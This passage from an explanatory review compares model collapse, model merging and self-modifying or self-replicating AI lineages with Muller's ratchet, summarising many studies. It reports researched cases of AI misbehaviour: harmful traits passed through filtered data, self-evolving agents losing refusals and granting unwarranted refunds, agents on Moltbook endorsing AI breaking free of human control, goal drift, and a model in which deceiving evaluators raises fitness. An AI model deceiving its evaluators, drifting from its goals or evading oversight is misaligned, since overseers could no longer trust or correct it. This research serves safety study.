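Merging also fails when parents have learned to answer the same question in different ways. Gilestro trained two small image classifiers with conflicting labels for some of the same image classes, then averaged the two networks. As the share of conflicting classes rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97 to 3 per cent. In language models, he could partly predict the damage by asking both parents the same questions before merging and counting how often they disagreed. He found no detectable connection between the damage and how similar the changes in the parents' weights were.

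### Six generations of merging

Gilestro's longest experiment followed three lineages of a language model with 1.5 billion weights through six generations. In each generation, every lineage learned a new skill, such as answering science questions or completing everyday scenarios, from 300 examples. It also trained on 150 stored examples of skills it had already learned. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over all six skills and three repeats.

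| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge until generation 2, then stop | 0.79 |
| Merge every generation with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge every generation with another lineage | 0.27 |

Lineages that always merged with a contemporary kept up with the unmerged ones for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Conflicting answer formats seemed a likely cause, because one skill required "yes" or "no" and another "1" or "2". Gilestro repeated the experiment with these two skills moved to the first two or the last two generations. Lineages that had to merge still collapsed, starting in generation 5 when the two skills came first and in generation 4 when they came last. The number of skills and the age of the adapters both rose with each generation, so the experiment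 cannot show which mattered.

A stored ancestor was a much better merging partner than a contemporary. It used the same answer formats as its descendant and lacked only the three most recent skills. Gilestro compares this to a seed bank, which lets a plant population breed with its ancestors. Even so, merging with an ancestor was worse than never merging, probably because averaging weakened the skills that the ancestor had not yet learned.

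The experiment gives little evidence on whether merging can rescue a decaying lineage, because the unmerged lineages did not decay. Their stored examples kept old skills intact, and accuracy on the first skill rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88. In Chao's work with the φ6 virus, by contrast, the researchers crossed lines that had already lost fitness. Another of Gilestro's experiments was closer to Chao's. He trained two image classifiers separately until each had forgotten the classes that only the other had seen, and each scored about 50 per cent. A network made by averaging the two scored 95.5 per cent. The two had forgotten different classes and did not contradict each other, so each could supply what the other lacked.

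The evidence on merging comes from small models and mostly from three to five repeats. Gilestro discloses that two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote the code, ran the experiments under his direction and drafted the text. Independent replication would be especially useful for the result with stored ancestors, which rests on a single set of tasks.

### How far the comparison with the ratchet goes

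Gilestro compares the permanent loss of items with Muller's ratchet, but notes that he did not model the mutations that drive the ratchet. In his basic model, no new items arise and none is better than another, so nothing corresponds to U or s in Haigh's model. Rare items vanish as harmless variants do in a small population.

The population also differs, because Gilestro's model treats each of the n training samples as an individual. A child model trained on two million samples therefore has two million founders, so a lineage with one AI model per generation is not as narrow as a colony restarted from one cell.

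Trained models do add something like mutations. Later generations of Shumailov's models produced text that the first model would never have produced, and Gilestro's sequence generators kept producing false items. If these errors are harmful and build up faster than developers remove them, the process would be more like the ratchet. To show this, an experiment would have to follow many competing models, count the errors in each, and check whether the least damaged ones disappear despite selection in their favour.

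Loss is also easier to reverse than in an asexual lineage, because a model can relearn a lost fact from a single generation's real data. A fact found in 1 of every 10,000 real samples would reappear after about 1,000 generations if each generation included ten real samples, and usually within one or two generations if each included 10,000. In this respect, real data resemble the DNA from healthy bacteria that restored Lindahl's damaged *E. coli* strains.

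The reversal depends on keeping a reliable outside source. In one of Gilestro's simulations, a population that adopted its own collapsed output as its new reference never recovered the lost items, whatever real data it received afterwards.

Real data can also guide selection. Gilestro simulated 60 agents evolving over 80 generations, with combinations of 12 traits that determined their performance. When he scored them only on agreement with one another, they settled on a shared wrong answer. He notes that this follows from the design, since rewarding agreement produces agreement. The result still matters for developers who use models to grade the output of similar models, because such grading may not remove errors that all the models share.

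### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Gilestro's basic model assumes that an item reaches the child only if a training sample contains it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that traits can also pass on through unrelated data. They studied distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's output. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training.

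The same happened with harmful behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which in earlier work had made models give harmful answers on many other subjects. The teacher wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining sequences gave harmful answers to harmless questions about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of normal teachers. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8 per cent, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and any sign of harmful intent.

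Filtering the training data to stop errors from building up is a form of purifying selection, but it can remove only what the filter detects. In these experiments the trait spread through details of the output that did not look harmful. Testing the finished student may reveal the trait, but only if the test includes questions that bring it out.

The student acquired the trait only if it and the teacher started from the same base model or from ones that behaved very similarly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, apparently because they share a starting point, but most other pairs did not. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small training step towards any of the teacher's outputs generally moves it towards the teacher's other behaviour too. Restarting a lineage from an unrelated base model should therefore block this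 kind of inheritance, but not the inheritance of traits that are visible in the data.

Hidden transmission might also preserve useful abilities that a finite sample leaves out. But Cloud and colleagues tested strong tendencies in the teacher, such as a favourite animal, so their results do not show that rare facts survive this way.

### How likely collapse is in practice

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that the public debate greatly exaggerates the danger. Schaeffer also worked with Gerstgrasser on the accumulation experiments. Their main objection is that many of the alarming results depend on the assumption that developers discard all earlier data after training each model, but developers collect more data over time. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Leading companies also have large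 collections of text from before AI-generated writing became common.

Researchers also disagree about what collapse means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not call it collapse because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues raise a similar point about Shumailov's language model. In an earlier version of that study, the error rose, then fell, and settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model.

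The definition explains much of the apparent conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). Its mathematical analysis found that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse is generally worse in larger models once synthetic data differ enough from real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop further progress. Both papers compare a model with one trained only on real data, so their results do not show that each generation must be worse than the last. Gilestro's formula is consistent with these results, because a lineage with some real data stops losing diversity but always settles somewhat below its source.

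In theory, models can collapse even when data accumulate. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that the sample size grows slowly with the number of generations. It also gives examples outside those assumptions in which collapse comes arbitrarily fast. These examples are artificial, so they show that the assumptions matter but not that real systems violate them.

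Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that total collapse would be extremely slow. In the ideal sampling model, the time until only one item remains grows with the size of the training set. Public text contains about a quadrillion tokens, so developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. Rare content could disappear much sooner. If a child model trains only on its parent's output, an item that appears once in a training set has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the next generation's sample, however large the set is. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare content to disappear, but they cannot say how much or how fast.

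Other researchers agree that the main weakness is rare content. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that generated text tends to leave out rare content from the original data, and describes keeping some of the human-written data as the simple remedy. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), Xie and Hu still call collapse a critical issue.

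An archive of human text can work much like a master copy if developers train every new model on all of it. Sampling then cannot remove any item from the data, although a model may still fail to learn something that appears only a few times. The risk is greater where developers rely mostly on synthetic data. Gilestro cites documented cases in which over 98 per cent of the data for alignment training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves, came from other models. Knowledge newer than the archive is also at greater risk, because developers have to collect it from a web that already contains a great deal of machine-written text.

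## AI systems that copy or rewrite themselves

An AI system with access to its own files can copy its weights exactly. It can also make a modified successor by changing the weights, training a new model on its own output, or editing the notes and instructions it works from. A file fingerprint cannot show whether these changes are errors, so what survives from one generation to the next depends mostly on how people or programs choose which successors to keep.

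### Mutated weights

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether small language models can reproduce and evolve. In one experiment, each model's 10,761 weights served as its genome. The model wrote a short program that copied the weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the next model. The program also contained a table of moves for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Models that played better left more offspring.

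Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, about one weight changed per copy on average, and most populations died out. At the lowest rate, about one copy in 31 had any change. The share of models that could still reproduce fell at every mutation rate, and faster at higher rates.

Hintze calls this a mutational meltdown, like the one Lynch and colleagues modelled. About 70 per cent of the text was the copying program, so most mutations that changed the text damaged a model's ability to reproduce. Selection for better play could not make up for this. On average, the surviving models got 57 to 60 per cent of the game's trials right, up from 50 per cent at the start. Hintze did not count the harmful mutations in each model, so the experiment shows the meltdown but not whether the models with the fewest harmful mutations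 disappeared step by step beforehand.

Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived, and their weights stopped mutating. The same two-character change to the program text had arisen independently in each population, and it made the computer skip the instruction that altered the weights. For 20 generations, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent.

Selection favours switching off mutation because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. If a fifth of a mutating model's children have a fatal error, a model that copies itself perfectly leaves 25 per cent more working offspring. That could be a bigger advantage than getting better at the game, where handling one more of the 80 trials correctly raised fitness by only 20 per cent. With a 25 per cent advantage, the descendants of a single perfect copier would make up half of a population of 100 after about 20 generations,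 if chance didn't remove them early on.

Selection lowers mutation rates in living things for the same reason, but not to zero, because greater accuracy takes more time and energy, and genetic drift overwhelms selection for very small improvements. A program can stop mutating altogether. This halts the ratchet but doesn't reverse it, because the population keeps the damage it has already accumulated and can no longer improve.

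Hintze also tried to prevent freezing by giving every child identical to its parent a fitness of zero. All 80 further populations, 20 at each mutation rate, died out. At the lowest rate, extinction was almost inevitable because about 97 of every 100 children were identical to their parents. We can therefore learn little from this result about whether slow mutation could keep a population healthy.

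### Selected and unselected traits

In other experiments, the genome was a text that each model wrote out. A computer used this text to train a new model, so any writing mistakes passed to the next generation. Hintze followed single lineages in which the best of a few children replaced its parent at every step.

One lineage's text included 100 facts, such as the capital of France. Hintze selected for accurate and efficient copying, and the facts affected neither. After 300 steps, 26 facts had mutated. The model still answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly, so at least ten of the mutated facts must still have led to the right answer. Each fact had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of mutating at each step. At that rate, half of them would have changed after about 700 steps.

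A short story in another text lost its title and about 40 per cent of its length. Selection may have contributed to this loss, because a shorter text took fewer resources to copy.

Hintze selected the third lineage only for its score in the block game, and it played perfectly after 107 steps. Meanwhile, its copying machinery decayed. An early mutation doubled the computation each copy needed, and a later one removed 3 of the 12 options that new versions of the game table could try. Neither mutation stopped the lineage from reproducing, so selection for a high score did not remove them.

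This decay is not Muller's ratchet, because selection never favoured the facts and so a larger population would not have protected them. The facts resemble an endosymbiont's genes for surviving in soil, which are of no use inside its host.

Hintze reports only one lineage of each kind, so the exact rates could easily have been different. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code and ran the experiments, and Hintze checked the results.

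### What a child model learns from its parent

A large language model cannot output everything it has learned in a single text, so its child has to learn from samples of its output, as in the experiments on model collapse. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights. The child started with random weights and trained on about two billion tokens of its parent's output, which took around two days on a rented chip.

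The child learned to reproduce the genome, which here means the program for making the next child, almost exactly. But on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, it kept only about a third of its parent's margin over chance. For example, if guessing gives 25 per cent on a test and the parent scores 55, a child that keeps a third of the margin scores 35.

The program did better than the general knowledge because Hintze's training procedure included many exact copies of the program, while everything else appeared only as often as the parent generated it. The child kept more of the facts on which its parent was most confident, and agreed with its parent least on text unlike the parent's own output.

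Hintze measured only one generation. If later generations also kept a third of the margin each time, about a ninth would remain after two generations and about 1 per cent after four. They might lose less, though, because the first child probably keeps the material that is easiest to pass on.

It is also unclear how much further training would help. One curve fitted to the results levels off at 41 per cent of the parent's margin, but a straight line, which would keep rising, fits just as well. Hintze estimates that a child trained on ten billion tokens would know about two-thirds of what its parent knows, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 41 per cent.

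### Agents that change their own memory and methods

Hintze did not test a model that copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy further. Some existing AI agents do something similar by saving notes about past tasks, rewriting their own procedures or training on data they have generated. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running code or using websites.

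In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how an agent's safety behaviour changes when it modifies itself in these ways. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. In another, an automatic search spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps an agent followed to write code. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents for harmful code, and also tried adding a short warning to each agent's instructions.

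| | Before | After self-modification | With a warning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved strategies: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Saved strategies: produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New sequence of steps: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New sequence of steps: produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The way the new procedure chose its answers probably explains the second result. It made three attempts at each task and chose among them, tending to prefer the more detailed answer. A refusal contains little detail, so such a procedure refuses only if all three attempts do. If each attempt refused independently 36.3 per cent of the time, all three would refuse 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the 5.6 per cent that Shao and colleagues measured. The underlying model need not have changed. The search selected for working code, and refusing harmful requests was an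 unselected trait, like Hintze's facts.

The agent with saved strategies also kept its original weights. Without those strategies, the same model still refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests, so deleting them should restore its earlier behaviour. A population that reproduces without recombination cannot so easily recover its least-loaded class, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations, once that class is lost.

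Changes to the weights are harder to undo. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training on tasks it had made up itself, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. In two models with 7 billion weights, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. A little extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original rate. Restoring the original weights would recover the lost safety but discard everything the model had learned since.

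Safety can also fall suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved acceptably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60, it was offering refunds it should have refused. The timing means little because this was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check. But the sudden fall makes sense, because one misleading success can influence every later decision that draws on the same memory.

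*SEABench* (2026) criticises the study for relying on short tasks and ready-made tests, which miss changes that emerge slowly or only in certain settings. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the cause of a change in safety easier to identify by keeping the underlying model fixed. The agent gathers experience on harmless tasks, such as household chores, and the researchers then give it a separate set of harmful instructions. Any change in safety must come from the stored experience.

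These studies show that self-modification can weaken safety behaviour, in some cases severely. They do not test for the ratchet, because none follows a population of competing agents over many generations or selects for safety.

### Must an isolated system lose its safety?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a group of AI agents cannot both keep improving itself and stay safe while isolated from outside correction.

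The argument begins with an ideal pattern of safe behaviour that people would approve of. A trained model contains some information about this pattern. In an isolated system, each new version depends only on the version before it. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, later versions therefore cannot contain more information about the pattern than earlier ones did. Similarly, a student who copies another student's lecture notes can't learn more about the lecture from them than the notes contain.

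The theorem rules out a rise in information but allows it to stay constant, as it does when a student copies the notes perfectly and as it did in Hintze's frozen populations. To show that information falls, Wang and colleagues need two further assumptions. The first is that some kinds of safe behaviour have become so rare that a training sample is likely to miss them. The second is that when an answer and everything similar to it are missing from the sample, training makes that answer less likely.

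Work on model collapse suggests that both assumptions are plausible for models that train only on their own output. But Wang and colleagues do not show that either holds for every isolated system. They write in their formal result that such systems "typically" become less safe, though in their summary they call a safe one "impossible".

Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the agents with the original model at regular intervals and returning to an earlier version if the two differ too much. This remedy also shows that isolation matters less than it seems, because it uses only a stored copy of the original model and no new information from outside. They have not tested this or their other remedies, which include outside checks on the training data and deleting unsafe memories.

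Much of their evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there elaborated an invented religion called Crustafarianism, agreed with one another's calls for AI to break free of human control, and repeated stock replies unrelated to the conversation. These are selected examples without a comparison group, so they can show that such things happen, but not how often or whether they became more common over time.

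Moltbook was not isolated from human input either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some people ran large spam campaigns through the platform. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), one researcher found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. The theory is also about models that retrain on their own output, while posts on Moltbook change what other agents read but don't retrain them.

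Wang and colleagues also ran two small isolated systems built on a model with 8 billion weights, for 20 rounds each. In the first system, the agents trained on questions they set one another. When given 50 harmful requests combined with an automated attack that tries to get around a model's safeguards, this system gave answers whose harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 over the run, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the second system, the agents only stored summaries of their conversations. It lost its resistance to attack more slowly than the first, but its answers to factual questions became less truthful faster.

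These measurements fit the theory but test it only weakly. The model was already easy to attack at the start, since a score of 1 means no harm. Wang and colleagues compared the two isolated systems only with each other, not with one that received outside corrections, so the decline may have come from the repeated updates rather than the isolation.

### Changes of goal over long runs

An agent can keep refusing harmful requests and still stop pursuing the goal it was given. *Technical Report* (2025) measured how far language-model agents strayed from an instructed goal when their surroundings offered competing ones. Researchers call this "goal drift", which is unrelated to genetic drift. The agents worked through more than 100,000 tokens in a single run. All of them strayed further when the task required them to adapt over a long period and their surroundings pushed against the goal. This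 seems to happen partly because agents increasingly continue the patterns in their own earlier text as a run gets longer.

Change within one run becomes heritable only if the agent saves it, since the next run can otherwise start again from the original instructions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how this could happen. An agent writes an inaccurate summary of a task and builds a reusable skill on it, and the skill's apparent success reinforces the mistake. Deleting the summary may not help, because the skill no longer depends on it. The same survey cautions that experiments in which models behave differently when they appear to be observed do not by themselves show that goals change from one update to the next.

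*SAHOO* (2026) proposes an index for detecting such changes during self-improvement, based on differences in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical patterns of a system's output. It reports that explicit checks kept alignment stable on three kinds of test task while performance improved. But the index measures changes in output, and a system's goals could change without affecting its output on the test tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the effect of longer sequences of updates as an open question.

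### Locked copies

Nobody has measured goals over many generations of self-improving AI, so we have to rely partly on theory. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI programs that design their own successors. Biological mutations are small and random, but an AI could redesign its successor completely, so Harris represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree in which no program returns to an earlier design. In the model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people decide to give its successors.

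Fitness in this model does not always increase. If each program designs only one kind of successor, which is always slightly worse than itself, there are no better variants for selection to favor, as in a line of bacteria restarted from a single cell. Fitness can then fall to zero.

The outcome changes if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and can only produce further copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value the lineage can reach.

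Suppose that limit is 2, and at least 10 per cent of every program's successors are locked copies. The programs fall into two groups, locked ones with a fitness above 1.9 and all the rest. The second group cannot multiply by more than 1.9 per generation. Its members with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't exceed that rate. Its other members are unlocked programs with a higher fitness, and each loses at least a tenth of its successors to the first group, leaving at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

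Programs with a fitness close to 2 are reachable, so a locked line with a fitness of 1.95, for example, will eventually appear. Over 500 generations, it grows more than 400,000 times as much as a line with a fitness of 1.9, and locked programs above 1.9 take over. The same reasoning applies to any threshold just below 2, so average fitness must approach 2.

A weaker condition does not have this effect. If each program has only a 10 per cent chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, Harris can guarantee only that long-run growth stays above a tenth of the maximum, or 0.2 in this example, and average fitness can fluctuate forever. If fitness has no upper limit, poor programs can reappear in large numbers even with locked copies.

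The theorem leaves out chance, which drives Muller's ratchet. Harris calculates expected proportions, so no program ever disappears by accident, and a small share of unlocked programs can keep searching for improvements indefinitely. In a real population, that share can fall to zero. Suppose 100 programs are equally fit and a tenth of each unlocked program's successors are locked. If no better program appears, fewer than one unlocked program is expected to remain after about 44 generations. The population would then be stuck at the best fitness it had reached, like Hintze's frozen populations. Keeping a few unlocked programs running would avoid this.

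### Fitness and the original goals

A locked copy preserves a program as it was when copied, including its goals. But under Harris's theorem, the fittest copies are the ones that multiply. Suppose the first program has a fitness of 1 and a later design has a fitness of 2. Even if the first program leaves locked copies of itself, their number relative to the later design halves every generation. The first program's goals survive in the population only if the fitter designs also have them, or if people allocate computing power in a way that rewards those goals.

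Deception can be an advantage if people judge the programs. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its skill at misleading evaluators, and the two are inherited independently. A program with 5 points of ability and 2 of deception is then fitter than an honest one with 5 points of ability. With locked copies and an upper limit on fitness, the population converges to the highest reachable level of both. Treating the two as additive and independent is a simplification, and the conclusion might change if deception made a program less capable or easier to detect.

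Rare disasters can still happen when average fitness is high. If a program's expected benefit to people depends smoothly on its fitness and has a lower limit, the average benefit settles at the value for maximum fitness. But if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, the average benefit can be disastrous even when almost every program is close to maximum fitness.

Harris tentatively recommends allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgement, because such tests would not specifically reward deceiving people. He notes that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. One of Hintze's experiments shows how an automatic criterion can fail badly. In an early version, models reproduced in proportion to how few resources they used to train a successor, whether or not that successor worked. This strongly favoured a mutation that left its carriers barely training at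 all. In generation 17, one such mutant took 99 of the 100 places for parents. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.
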